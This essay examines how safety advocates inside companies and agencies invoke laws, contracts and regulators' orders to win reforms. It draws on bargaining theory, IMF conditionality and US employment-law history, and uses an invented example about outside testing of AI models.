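# How safety advocates inside organisations use outside requirements to win reforms

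## What the practice is and who takes part

People who want safer practice inside a company, a hospital or a public agency often lack the power to order it. Many instead cite an outside rule, such as a law, a regulator's order or a contract clause, and argue that it requires the organisation to do what they were already asking for. This practice is well known in corporate security. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of information security, and concluded that pointing to compliance obligations was a "tried-and-true way to win budget". Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of staff who work on the harms of AI systems and found that these staff also "frequently invoke regulatory risk" to win support from colleagues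 and managers.

In an invented example, a company trains large AI models and sells access to them. Its security lead wants outside testers to spend three weeks attacking the next model before release. The head of product refuses because this would delay the launch. For the model after that, the lead asks again with a longer memo, and the head of product refuses because the company's own team has already run tests. Then the sales department signs up a bank whose contract requires an independent party to test each new model before the bank's staff use it. The lead takes the clause to the company's lawyers, who agree that it covers the next release. The head of product then books the testers, even though the model is no more dangerous than before and the argument for testing it is no better.

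### The people involved

The security lead in this story is an *internal safety advocate*, someone inside an organisation who wants it to adopt a safety measure but cannot order it alone. For some people, this is most of the job. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) reports that many of its interviewees acted as advocates among their colleagues, and that weak enforcement of existing regulations makes this harder. "Responsible AI" is the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. The two refusals in the story are also realistic. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development, and many describe pushback from leaders when it would cost money or delay a launch.

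The head of product is a *veto holder*, a person or unit inside the organisation whose refusal is enough to stop a measure. An organisation may have several, one above another. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) describes a plan, published in December 2023, in which an advisory group reviews safety reports, executives make the decisions, and the board can reverse them. An advocate in that advisory group has to persuade the executives or hope that the board overrules them.

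People who can veto a measure are often poor judges of it. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of how company boards oversee cybersecurity, found that boards without expertise tend to ask their security chief questions like "How are we doing?", and that some rely on the same chief to coach them in overseeing security. A director in that position has little besides the advocate's word that a danger is real. The director can check what a contract says much more easily, since any lawyer can read it.

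Legal and compliance staff rarely want the measure or oppose it, but they have power over it because they decide whether the requirement applies and what would satisfy it. In the invented case, the outcome depends mostly on how they interpret the word "independent". If the lawyers had decided that a separate team within the company counted as an independent party, the security lead would have gained nothing from the bank's clause. Deng and colleagues note that the regulatory argument works particularly well in organisations with established legal and compliance departments, where legal exposure already gets attention and money.

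Because so much depends on the lawyers' reading, people also dispute what that reading was. In May 2026 Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's. Murati now runs another AI company and Musk owns a competitor, so this is not neutral evidence. Still, by her account, the reason given for bypassing a safety review was that the lawyers had found it unnecessary.

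The last participant is the outsider who can enforce a requirement, in this case the bank. An *external requirement* is a law, regulator's order, court order, contract term or certification rule that outsiders can enforce against the organisation. The bank doesn't need to know that the security lead exists, or care about anything beyond its own systems. Business partners sometimes hold a similar position over AI developers. Microsoft has described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI (the name also appears in reports of Murati's testimony), for which the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release. But the bank is probably not the typical outsider. When Moore and colleagues asked the executives in their study to rank what drove security spending, compliance and the perceived reduction of risk came far ahead of everything else,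 and only a few picked customer requirements. However, Deng and colleagues cite two more recent studies in which work on explaining AI decisions made progress once customers visibly asked for it.

### The kinds of requirement

What an advocate can do with a requirement depends on who stands behind it and on whether the organisation can simply rewrite it.

| Kind | Who enforces it | What a breach costs | How easily the organisation can change it |
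|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A public prosecutor or agency; sometimes private plaintiffs | Fines or damages, occasionally criminal charges | Only by lobbying the legislature |
| Regulator's order | The agency, if necessary through the courts | Fines, closer supervision, sometimes a halt to sales | By appeal or by negotiation with the agency |
| Court-approved settlement | The court, often with an outside monitor | Penalties for contempt, stricter or longer supervision | Only with the court's approval |
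| Contract term | The other party | Damages, a lost customer or supplier | By renegotiation, if the other party agrees |
| Certification rule | The certifying body and its auditors | Loss of the certificate and of customers who insist on it | It cannot rewrite the standard, but it can choose another scheme or certify less of its business |
| Self-imposed policy | The board; staff and press through publicity; a regulator where a law applies | Embarrassment and lost trust; fines only where a law applies | By its own decision |

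A requirement's formal legal rank is a bad guide to how much it affects a company. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, is a full statute, but amendments cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law's large developers are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A regulator's order, by contrast, can stop sales. In 2026 US Commerce Department export controls briefly forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported.

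Orders can also place duties on individual executives. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has long used orders against companies with poor data security. *Navigating new federal state data privacy compliance duties*, a 2020 guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes orders that require an outside assessor to review the company's security programme and senior officers to certify compliance under oath each year. An officer who has to sign such a statement has a personal reason to listen when the security lead says something is missing.

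Many of these orders begin as settlements. The Westin Research Center's *What FTC enforcement actions teach us* (2014) counted at least 47 cases since 2002 in which the agency had faulted a company's privacy or security programme, and almost all ended in a settlement. The settlements usually required a trained officer in charge and regular risk assessments, but gave few specifics. An FTC settlement normally becomes an order of the agency, whereas a *consent decree* is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce, often with an outside monitor.

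The bottom row of the table shows a *self-imposed requirement*, a rule that an organisation publishes for itself and can change without an outsider's agreement. Its force comes from publicity, from the board or from a law that holds the organisation to its word. Among AI developers, the important example is the *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards it then applies. OpenAI's 2023 plan and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are both safety frameworks. Someone inside the organisation has to enforce such a policy. In 2024 OpenAI announced, in *An update on our safety & security practices*, that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee overseeing critical safety measures in development and release.

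### Neither plain compliance nor plain persuasion

The practice requires someone inside the organisation who wanted the measure for their own reasons, before the outside requirement arrived or at least independently of it. Most of what companies do about rules is ordinary compliance. For example, a legislature demands a yearly report that nobody in the company wanted, and the legal department writes it.

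It also differs from persuasion on the merits, where the advocate convinces the veto holder that a measure prevents enough harm to justify its cost. Such persuasion seems to happen more where the people at the top already care. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that the odds of adopting each responsible practice were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high in workplaces with committed leadership as in those with no such support. This is a correlation, and companies with committed leaders may hire people who would have adopted these practices anyway. The security interviews fit the same pattern. Three of the four executives who told Moore and colleagues that top management did not support them also said that compliance was their main way to get more money, while the most effective security chiefs avoided resting their case on it. Four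 people is a tiny sample, but the pattern makes sense because an advocate whose reasons already convince the boss has less need of a law.

The two are hard to separate in practice. Advocates commonly tell leaders that responsible AI work is good for the company in the long run, and Deng and colleagues list lower legal and regulatory risk among the benefits advocates mention. A veto holder who thinks mainly about profit will count avoiding a likely fine among a reform's merits. Some reforms also have no real opponent. Everybody agrees that the company should write down its testing procedure, but every quarter something more urgent comes up. A *forcing function* is a requirement or public goal that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise postpone.

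Even after the organisation accepts that a requirement applies, the advocate may get much less than the measure they wanted. *Minimum compliance* is the cheapest action that the organisation believes will satisfy a requirement, which for the invented company might be a two-day test by the least demanding firm the bank will accept. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of people who attack generative AI systems to find their faults, said that the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. *Symbolic compliance* means policies, offices or documents that make the organisation look compliant without changing daily practice, such as a test report that nobody on the release team opens. Deng and colleagues warn that the committees and review procedures spreading through AI companies could become symbolic if they do not shape product decisions.

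### Telling cause from pretext

The practice has worked only if, without the requirement, the organisation would never have adopted the measure or would have adopted it much later. An observer usually sees only that the measure followed the requirement, and has to guess what would have happened without it.

Advocates rarely record that they used a law as a pretext, meaning that they cited it in place of their real reason. The pretext need not be a lie, since the law may well apply, but admitting to it in writing would weaken the argument and might create a legal problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that legal considerations can lead employees of AI companies to censor themselves, and that a review may help to establish negligence in court if it shows that a company knew of possible harms and did not respond appropriately. A company's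 lawyers would worry about a memo in which the security lead explains that the model has seemed dangerous for two years and that the bank's contract is a convenient excuse. The best evidence therefore comes from confidential interviews, which record what people say they do. Interviews are less reliable on whether an argument changed the outcome, because the person who made it is not ideally placed to judge.

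Researchers may miss cases because records are missing, but they may also overcount by including measures that organisations would have adopted anyway. In the security interviews, several executives told Moore and colleagues that invoking compliance was the most reliable way to get a project funded. But most of those conversations took place just after a much-publicised breach at the health insurer Anthem, 88 per cent of participants reported growing budgets, and most said that getting money was not difficult. Under those conditions, some of the projects that won funding on a compliance argument would surely have won it on another.

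The order of events also doesn't show whether a law caused a reform. Deng and colleagues found that companies write policies and create positions because they expect regulation, so a measure can precede the law that caused it. A developer that obeys a law may also be doing what it did before the law existed. Brookings notes that the governance of frontier AI rested largely on voluntary commitments before SB 53 turned them into statute. The effect of informal pressure is even harder to judge. OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after the Trump administration pressed for a staggered release, and Fortune quotes Altman on a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. An outsider cannot tell whether some of OpenAI's own safety staff had already wanted a slower release and used the officials' request to argue for it.

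Better evidence would resemble the invented case, with dated records of a veto holder refusing a reform and then changing their mind after an outside requirement arrived. Ideally, it would also include a similar company that had no contract with the bank and kept refusing. Researchers have hardly begun to collect such evidence inside the leading AI developers. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, in a search that ended in August 2025, concern older kinds of machine learning. Their review, five of whose nine authors work at Microsoft Research, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that still need study.

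## How a requirement changes an internal decision

The head of product at the invented company refused outside testing twice and then booked it. The argument for testing was no better than before, but the bank's clause had changed the consequences of refusing. Economists worked out much of the logic behind this in the 1950s, and political scientists later found ministers using foreign demands in the same way against opponents in their own governments.

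### The advantage of tied hands

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that a negotiator's freedom is often a handicap. He considered disputes in which both sides would accept any of a range of deals rather than none. Each side holds out for as long as it expects the other to give way. A side that visibly cannot give way will therefore win, which is why Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

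His main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as a final offer achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. Once the seller has seen the bet, they can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer hasn't lied, because the bet has made $16,000 their actual limit.

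The tactic fails if the seller never hears of the bet. If the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet never to accept less than $19,000, there is no sale. The seller can also offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling suggests preventing this by betting with someone who is hard to reach, or with so many people that nobody could gather them all.

People can also benefit from a constraint they didn't impose on themselves. Schelling mentions a rule at Yale that barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. An instructor facing an angry student could point to the rule. Some safety staff are in a similar position. An officer who must certify a security programme under oath, as some Federal Trade Commission orders require, can tell the head of product that they won't sign until the tests are done, even if the two disagree about how dangerous the model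 is.

The bank's clause works a little differently because it binds the company but not the security lead. If the lead dropped the matter, the company would still owe the bank a test. The clause helps the lead because the head of product can no longer easily skip the test. Schelling's house sale has only one person on each side, so it can't show how an obligation on a whole organisation helps one faction inside it.

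### Foreign pressure with friends at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a national leader as negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and one with the ministries, parties and interest groups at home that have to accept whatever the leader agrees abroad. The *win-set* is the range of foreign agreements that would get enough support at home in a yes-or-no decision. A small win-set ties the leader's hands, so the leader can truthfully tell foreign governments that parliament would never accept their proposal, but if it is too small, the two sides can't reach a deal.

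Putnam points out that people at home compare a proposed international deal with no deal, so the less they would lose without a deal, the fewer deals they will support. An outside requirement changes the same comparison inside an organisation by making refusal worse for the veto holder, so a measure they used to reject starts to look tolerable.

Putnam's main case is the economic summit at Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed to extra public spending and tax relief worth 1 per cent of national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter committed to ending price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Putnam found that officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry already wanted a stimulus, but had little hope of getting it past the finance ministry, the junior coalition party and the central bank. Most accounts had instead described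 the Germans as giving in to foreign pressure. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured.

Much the same happened in Tokyo and Washington. Japan's trade ministry and its allies used American pressure as one of their main arguments against the finance ministry. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports, because key economic officials in Washington wanted a tougher energy policy and the president's political aides did not.

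Putnam concluded that the reformers in each government would have stayed in the minority without foreign pressure, and that the pressure would have failed without their support. He conceded that it is hard to know what would have happened without the summit, and the insiders he quoted disagreed about how much the foreigners had contributed. A Japanese finance official put the foreign contribution at 70 per cent, and a trade official put it at half. But the policies did change, and the governments carried out nearly everything they had promised, which makes it hard to dismiss the summit as merely symbolic.

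He also warns that outside pressure can backfire, especially if people at home regard its source as an adversary.

### Governments that wanted conditions

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they cut budget deficits, raise interest rates or devalue their currency. Putnam noticed that Italian conservatives used IMF demands in 1974 and 1977 to get policies they could not have passed alone, whereas the conventional view is that governments dislike the conditions and accept them because they need the money. Vreeland (2003) developed Putnam's observation into a theory and set out to test it in *The IMF and Economic Development*.

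The theory depends on a finance minister being able to sign an IMF agreement without asking the legislature, even though carrying it out may need the consent of people who can block new policies. So a government that wants to cut spending signs first and goes to its opponents afterwards. If they refuse, the IMF can stop paying out its loan, which comes in instalments. The Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, almost always refuses to reschedule a country's debts unless the country is in good standing with the IMF. Private investors may also leave. Some opponents who would otherwise have defeated the plan give way to avoid these consequences.

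Vreeland adds two conditions for the tactic to work. The penalties must hurt the opponents, but they can easily hurt the government more, so signing is a gamble. The IMF must also be independent enough to punish the country, because opponents would not fear a threat that the minister could call off. Schelling's third party raises the same problem. As evidence that the threat is real, Vreeland cites an examination of 59 IMF agreements, which found that the IMF had restricted access to the loan 35 times.

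To find out whether governments ever want the conditions for their own sake, Vreeland looked for cases that the conventional view cannot easily explain. His companion article, *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?* (2003), draws on 7,011 yearly observations of 199 countries between 1952 and 2000. From these he picked Uruguay in 1990, which had the least need for a loan of any country in an IMF programme, and Tanzania in 1983, which had the greatest need of any country not in one. Vreeland concludes that Uruguay signed purely for the conditions. The Tanzanian government desperately needed money, but at times the IMF demanded such strict terms that it refused to sign.

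Choosing the most extreme cases can show that something happens, but it is a poor way to find out how often, and most governments that go to the IMF really are short of money. The book also contains statistical tests on many more countries, but a government's appetite for reform is hard to measure. Vreeland treats "political will" as an unobserved factor. His stand-in for it is the part of the outcome that his measured variables don't explain, which also includes the effects of everything else he could not measure.

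Other researchers have questioned each part of the argument. One doubt is that governments which bind themselves may be those that would have behaved well anyway. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined a different IMF commitment, a treaty article under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. It found that the legal obligation had little effect beyond the factors that had led states to sign. That result does not apply directly to loan programmes, where the IMF can withhold money. But the same difficulty arises when an organisation adopts a safety measure after a rule is introduced, because it might have adopted the measure without the rule.

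The IMF may also not be fully independent. Breen, who analysed agreements from 1997 to 2006, argues that the IMF's powerful member states support fewer binding conditions when suspending a loan would expose them to heavy losses. If so, the IMF is weakest as an outside enforcer when those states have the most to lose, and domestic opponents of reform can work that out.

The programmes may also succeed without frightening anyone. In *IMF as Signal* (Jeong, 2025), the government knows how much a reform will really cost, but the opposition doesn't. The government can't just tell the opposition the cost, because it has every reason to misstate it. A programme that brings extra burdens can credibly signal the reform's cost, and the two sides can then agree on how to share it. The equivalent inside a company would be a head of product who changes their mind because the bank's clause shows that serious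 customers worry about untested models.

Whichever mechanism is at work, it will help pass a bad policy as easily as a good one. After correcting for the kind of countries that sign up, Vreeland found that IMF programmes lowered economic growth and shifted income away from the poorest. A minister's success in outmanoeuvring opponents with the IMF's help is not evidence that the opponents were wrong.

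### An illustration in numbers

A small model makes the veto holder's decision easier to follow. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. For each option, the veto holder starts with what the option is worth to them in its own right, takes away what it costs, and then takes away the expected penalty:

$$\text{net value} = \text{own value} - \text{cost} - (\text{chance of a penalty} \times \text{size of the penalty})$$

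The security lead wants three weeks of outside testing (the *full measure*). This would cost $4 million, mostly by delaying the launch, and is worth $1 million to the head of product, who wants to avoid an embarrassing failure. With no rule in place, the full measure has a net value of $1 million − $4 million = −$3 million, while doing nothing has a net value of $0, so the head of product refuses.

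Suppose a law requires testing and sets a penalty of 1, which the company has a 20 per cent chance of paying if it does nothing. Inaction now costs 0.2 on average. The full measure still comes to −3 at best, so the law doesn't change the company's decision.

A different law sets the penalty at 3 per cent of yearly turnover. AI laws in force today include fines on both scales. With a turnover of 20,000, the penalty is 600. The company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of paying if it does nothing and a 0.1 per cent chance after the full measure. Inaction comes to −6, and the full measure to 1 − 4 − 0.6 = −3.6. If these were the only two options, the security lead would have won. With these chances, any penalty above about 333 would have been enough to make the full measure better than inaction.

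There is nearly always another option, however. The legal department could write a document for 0.2 that describes the company's existing tests in the language of the law. The document has no value in itself to the head of product, but it might satisfy a regulator. If it cuts the chance of a penalty to 0.4 per cent, its total value is −0.2 − 2.4 = −2.6, which is better than both alternatives. If it cuts the chance only to 0.9 per cent, its total value is −5.6, and the full measure is the best option.

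| Situation | Do nothing | Paperwork | Full measure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | −0.2 | −3.0 | Nothing |
| Penalty of 1, 20% chance | −0.2 | −0.2 at best | −3.0 at best | Nothing |
| Penalty of 600, paperwork leaves a 0.4% chance | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 | Paperwork |
| Penalty of 600, paperwork leaves a 0.9% chance | −6.0 | −5.6 | −3.6 | Full measure |

The last two rows differ only in how much protection the company expects to get from a document. An advocate therefore has to overcome minimum compliance as well as inaction, and a frightening penalty deters only inaction. In this example, the company does better with the full measure if the paperwork leaves more than about a 0.57 per cent chance of a fine. A larger fine could also make the full measure the better choice, but against the more effective paperwork it would have to exceed 933. An advocate inside the company has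 no say over fines, but may have some influence over what the lawyers believe a regulator will accept.

The model also suggests that persuasion still matters when there is a requirement. With no rule, the security lead would have to convince the head of product that the test is worth more than 4, but with the large penalty and the more effective paperwork, the threshold falls to 2. That may be realistic, since the head of product already values the test at 1.

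In practice, nobody can tell a 0.4 per cent chance from a 0.6 per cent one, so much depends on whose guess the head of product trusts. The calculation also assumes that the head of product feels the whole penalty, but the company pays the fine, while whoever promised the launch date bears the consequences of a delay. If the head of product cares about only a tenth of the fine, inaction comes to −0.6 and the full measure to −3.06, so he or she still refuses. This illustrates Vreeland's condition that the costs must reach the opponents themselves.

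### Agreement between departments

The model treats the company as one person choosing between options, but a reform often stalls without anyone in particular refusing it. To let outsiders attack an AI model before release, engineers have to set up access, lawyers have to draft a contract, the finance department has to find the money and the product team has to leave three weeks free. Each group might be willing to do its part if it were sure the others would do theirs, but none wants to set aside time for a test that then doesn't happen.

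A requirement with a date can solve this problem even if nobody fears the penalty. Everyone has read the same clause and knows that the others have read it, so each department can plan on the others taking part. Game theorists call such a shared reference point a *focal point*. Vreeland notes an argument that IMF programmes serve as focal points for investors, who use them to judge what other investors will do. A company's own published rule can serve the same purpose, as Anthropic's safety framework has done inside Anthropic.

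A requirement can also determine which version of a measure goes ahead. Putnam gives an example with two rival proposals, which can be adapted to the invented company. Suppose that 45 of 100 managers rank outside testers first, neither proposal second and a larger in-house team last. Another 45 rank the in-house team first, neither second and outside testers last. The other 10 rank the in-house team first, outside testers second and neither last. If the managers vote between the two proposals, the in-house team wins by 55 to 45. But if a contract requires outside testers, so that the only alternative is neither, outside testers win by the same margin.

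Companies seldom vote like this, but department heads count their allies. The example shows how a minority can get its version of a measure adopted because an outsider happened to name that version.

None of this works on a department that actually prefers to have no test. A common date helps people who want to act together, but someone who wants the project to fail will plan around the date.

### Giving way without admitting error

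The head of product has turned the security lead down twice, in front of colleagues. Agreeing now on the merits would suggest that two earlier models were released without a test they should have had. It would also encourage the security lead to ask for something else next month. The decision model includes neither of these drawbacks, which may matter more to some people than the cost of the test.

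Schelling saw the same difficulty in bargaining generally. A negotiator who concedes gives ground and also looks less firm in every later dispute, and so needs an excuse. Schelling advises the other party to help find one by showing that the concession is consistent with what the negotiator said before. The bank's clause is a very good excuse because it lets the head of product say that the company's own tests were always sufficient and that this customer happens to want more.

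The German government seems to have used the Bonn summit in this way. Putnam reports that participants often cited summit communiqués at home to make their policies look legitimate. One of Schmidt's aides privately called one such argument "not intellectually valid, but politically useful". An official who was slow to support the stimulus plan explained that even the cautious Bank for International Settlements, the central bankers' organisation, had supported it by the end. His explanation doesn't show whether he was persuaded or just glad of a respectable reason to stop resisting.

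The excuse has a drawback for the advocate. Schelling points out that the winning side must limit what it gains from a concession, or the other side won't make it. A security lead who tells everyone that the head of product has finally seen sense may therefore lose the test. Keeping quiet secures the test, but the head of product doesn't have to admit that models need it, and can refuse again when the company builds a model that the bank does not plan to use.

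## How advocates turn a general rule into a particular measure

The bank's clause in the invented case requires an independent party to test each new model. It doesn't specify three weeks, or what the testers should look for. Many laws are even vaguer, so whoever decides what they require can shape what the organisation does. American employment law is a well-studied example. The civil rights laws of the 1960s gave employers very little guidance on how to comply, and personnel managers spent the next two decades working out how to do so.

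### From a vague duty to a standard practice

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Bulletproofing the Workplace* (Bisom-Rapp, 1999) points out that the statute neither defined discrimination nor told employers to adopt any particular procedure. It was unclear even whether sex discrimination included discrimination against pregnant women. The Supreme Court decided that it didn't, and Congress then amended the law to include it.

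Employers worried little about any of this while penalties were rare. *The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) describes how that changed. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that a hiring test could be illegal because of its unequal effect on different groups, even if nobody had intended to discriminate. A year later Congress allowed the enforcement agency to bring lawsuits itself. Title VII suits rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 a year by the end of the decade. Meanwhile, the courts kept changing which hiring practices they accepted.

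Specialists offered employers ways to resolve this uncertainty. By the end of the 1970s one researcher had counted 33 new anti-discrimination practices in wide use. Sexual harassment is the clearest example of how a general rule became a list of measures. In 1980 the agency stated in guidelines that harassment violated Title VII but gave no guidance on how to prevent it. Writers in management journals then advised employers to train supervisors, hire ombudspersons, set up grievance procedures and open an equal-opportunity office to run these measures.

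Advisers tended to recommend measures that suited their own interests. Benefits consultants argued that only experts could design a pension plan that satisfied the 1974 pension law, and personnel writers said anti-discrimination rules were a good reason to build a personnel system. Earlier studies cited by Dobbin and Sutton found that employers with a personnel office were less likely to open a separate anti-discrimination office, apparently because personnel managers preferred to take on the work themselves.

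Employers also adopted these measures for reasons other than fear of a lawsuit. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) studied the spread of formal grievance procedures for non-union employees. In her account, the civil rights laws made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and a formal procedure was a recognisable way to look fair. Organisations were more exposed to this pressure if they were large, were close to the public sector or had a well-developed personnel function. As more employers adopted the procedure, an employer without one would have found that harder to justify.

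In the last step, judges' ideas of compliance come to depend on structures that employers devised, a process that Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call *legal endogeneity* in *When organizations rule*. In two 1998 rulings, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. A policy with a complaints procedure became a standard way to show this. Eighteen years after the guidelines, a measure that journals had merely recommended carried legal weight. A personnel manager asking for a complaints procedure in 1999 could refer the chief executive to the company's lawyers for confirmation, rather than offering only an interpretation of the law, as in 1981.

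*How HR Created Affirmative Action* (Glass, 2011), a review of Dobbin's later history of the period, calls equal opportunity policy "a revolution from within American corporations waged by personnel managers". That makes the managers sound like internal advocates, and some of them surely cared about discrimination. But Dobbin and Sutton also describe ambitious managers who saw a chance to expand their departments, and it is hard to tell from an article in a personnel journal which kind of manager wrote it.

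### An exaggerated threat of lawsuits

Under the American rule of *employment at will*, employers can normally dismiss anyone they have hired for an indefinite period, for a good reason, a bad reason or none. State courts developed most of the exceptions in the 1980s, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review (2001). One of these, the *implied-contract* exception, lets an employee sue if the employer has in effect promised, for example in a personnel manual, to dismiss people only for good cause. Estlund (2002), in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?*, notes that employers have a fairly reliable defence. In a 1985 New Jersey case, the court accepted that a prominent disclaimer could stop a manual from being binding.

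In *Professional Construction of Law*, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) compared the risk from this doctrine with what professionals told employers about it. They estimated the risk by surveying published cases in six states, then analysed articles in personnel and law journals. They found a "striking disparity" between the actual threat and the threat the journals described. Titles in their bibliography, such as "How to Avoid Wrongful Discharge Suits" and "Wrongful Discharge: The Tip of the Iceberg?", give an idea of the tone of the literature they cite.

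Published cases are an imperfect measure of risk, because employers settle many disputes before a court issues an opinion. A study by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Estlund, added settlements and lawyers' fees to the cost of judgments, and the total was still only about $10 per employee, or $100 per dismissal. Yet RAND concluded that employers chose the size of their workforces as if the cost were a hundred times as high, equivalent to a 10 per cent rise in wages. Estlund warns that this second estimate may be much too high, but says that even if it is ten times too high, employers were badly overestimating the cost.

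Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2002), in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, re-examined the effect on jobs by comparing states that had adopted different exceptions. In a later version, *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, they found that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment by 0.8 to 1.7 per cent, while the other two main exceptions had no robust effect on employment or wages. So employers did react to the doctrine, although much less than RAND had thought. Their reaction doesn't settle whether the journals were right, since employers who have read about an exaggerated threat will also hire fewer people.

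Both professions stood to gain from the exaggeration. Personnel managers were valuable to an employer partly because they could keep it out of court, so a bigger threat made them more important. Bisom-Rapp argues similarly that the lawyers who defended employers raised their standing by describing a danger and offering to reduce it. One lawyer who used to do this work has since written for SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, that in his seminars he presented personnel staff with worst cases, "the workplace plane crash equivalent", and ignored how likely they were.

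Large awards are very useful for this purpose. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, called wrongful-discharge litigation "a dangerously expensive threat to the nation's businesses" and cited a median award of $124,150 and individual awards of up to $20 million. An employer who hears only about the awards can't work out the risk, because the average cost per dismissal could still be $100 if hardly any dismissals lead to an award.

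Employers' own experience did little to correct the mistake. Estlund points out that a company that never faces an expensive lawsuit may conclude that its precautions are working. She allows that the company may be right, in which case the specialists were worth their pay. Employers also had a reason to distrust juries. Surveys by the law professor Pauline Kim found that about 90 per cent of employees believed it was illegal to dismiss someone out of personal dislike, and people like them serve on juries. Even so, seminars about risk should have included the odds.

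Fear of lawsuits led employers to adopt two measures that seem to contradict each other. Many set up hearings where an employee could challenge a dismissal before a fairly neutral company official. Many also added disclaimers to their handbooks saying that they could dismiss anyone at any time, for any reason. The hearings rarely came with a promise to dismiss people only for good cause, because that promise could itself have led to a lawsuit. An advocate can frighten an employer with a legal risk, but the employer still decides how to reduce it. An advocate who hoped that the threat of litigation would make dismissals fairer might therefore have got a hearing, or only a disclaimer in the handbook.

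### From legal reasons to business reasons

A measure that an organisation adopts because of a law can lose its justification when enforcement weakens. Dobbin and Sutton could study this because President Reagan cut enforcement of workplace regulation soon after taking office in 1981. His administration halved the staff of the office that oversaw affirmative action by federal contractors, told the workplace safety agency to reduce inspections and directed the equal employment agency to bring fewer lawsuits.

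Dobbin and Sutton collected histories from 279 public, private and nonprofit employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia, covering 1955 to 1985. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share with a personnel office doubled to 70 per cent. The share with a benefits office doubled to 35 per cent, and the share with a health and safety office doubled to over 30 per cent. The share with an equal-opportunity office or officer rose from zero to 40 per cent. No law had ordered employers to open any of these offices. For comparison, they looked at labour relations offices, which deal with unions and were not affected by any major new law in those years. These showed no general rise, so employers were probably not just adding departments of every kind.

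After 1980, employers kept creating the four other kinds of office at least as fast as before. Dobbin and Sutton attribute this to a change in how middle managers justified these offices. In 1975, writers in management journals recommended specialist offices as a way to obey the law. By 1985, writers in the same journals were arguing that these offices made a company more efficient. "Affirmative action" became "diversity", which supposedly improved design and marketing. Benefits departments were now meant to attract loyal staff and keep unions out.

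Safety managers did this too. In 1978 the safety agency lowered the legal limit for cotton dust, which causes a lung disease in textile workers, and the industry fought the rule up to the Supreme Court. At one company, managers automated production to reduce the dust and persuaded executives by documenting the productivity gains. If the government had later relaxed the limit, the company would still have had a reason to keep the machines.

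A business reason can also persuade employers who never worried much about the law. Dobbin and Sutton found 15 statistically significant links, in the period before the new laws, between an employer's characteristics, such as having a legal department, and its adoption of one of the four kinds of office. They found six in the 1970s and only one after 1980. By then all sorts of organisations were opening these offices, which fits the idea that the offices had become part of normal good management.

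The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Dobbin and Sutton measured when offices appeared, but took the changing reasons for them mainly from journals and textbooks, so they can't show that a particular executive kept an office because of the business argument. Employees could still sue under Title VII whatever Reagan's agencies did, and some employers may have opened offices for that reason. Health and safety offices fit the theory worst. The safety law dates from 1970, but adoption of these offices rose significantly only after 1980, when enforcement was weaker. The business argument may have mattered more than the law for these offices, or employers may have been slow to respond.

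An advocate who gives a new reason for a measure also takes a risk. If the security lead in the invented case starts to argue that outside testing attracts customers, the head of product can ask how many it has attracted. A low number would then count against a test that the lead wanted for safety reasons.

### Privacy officers with and without influence

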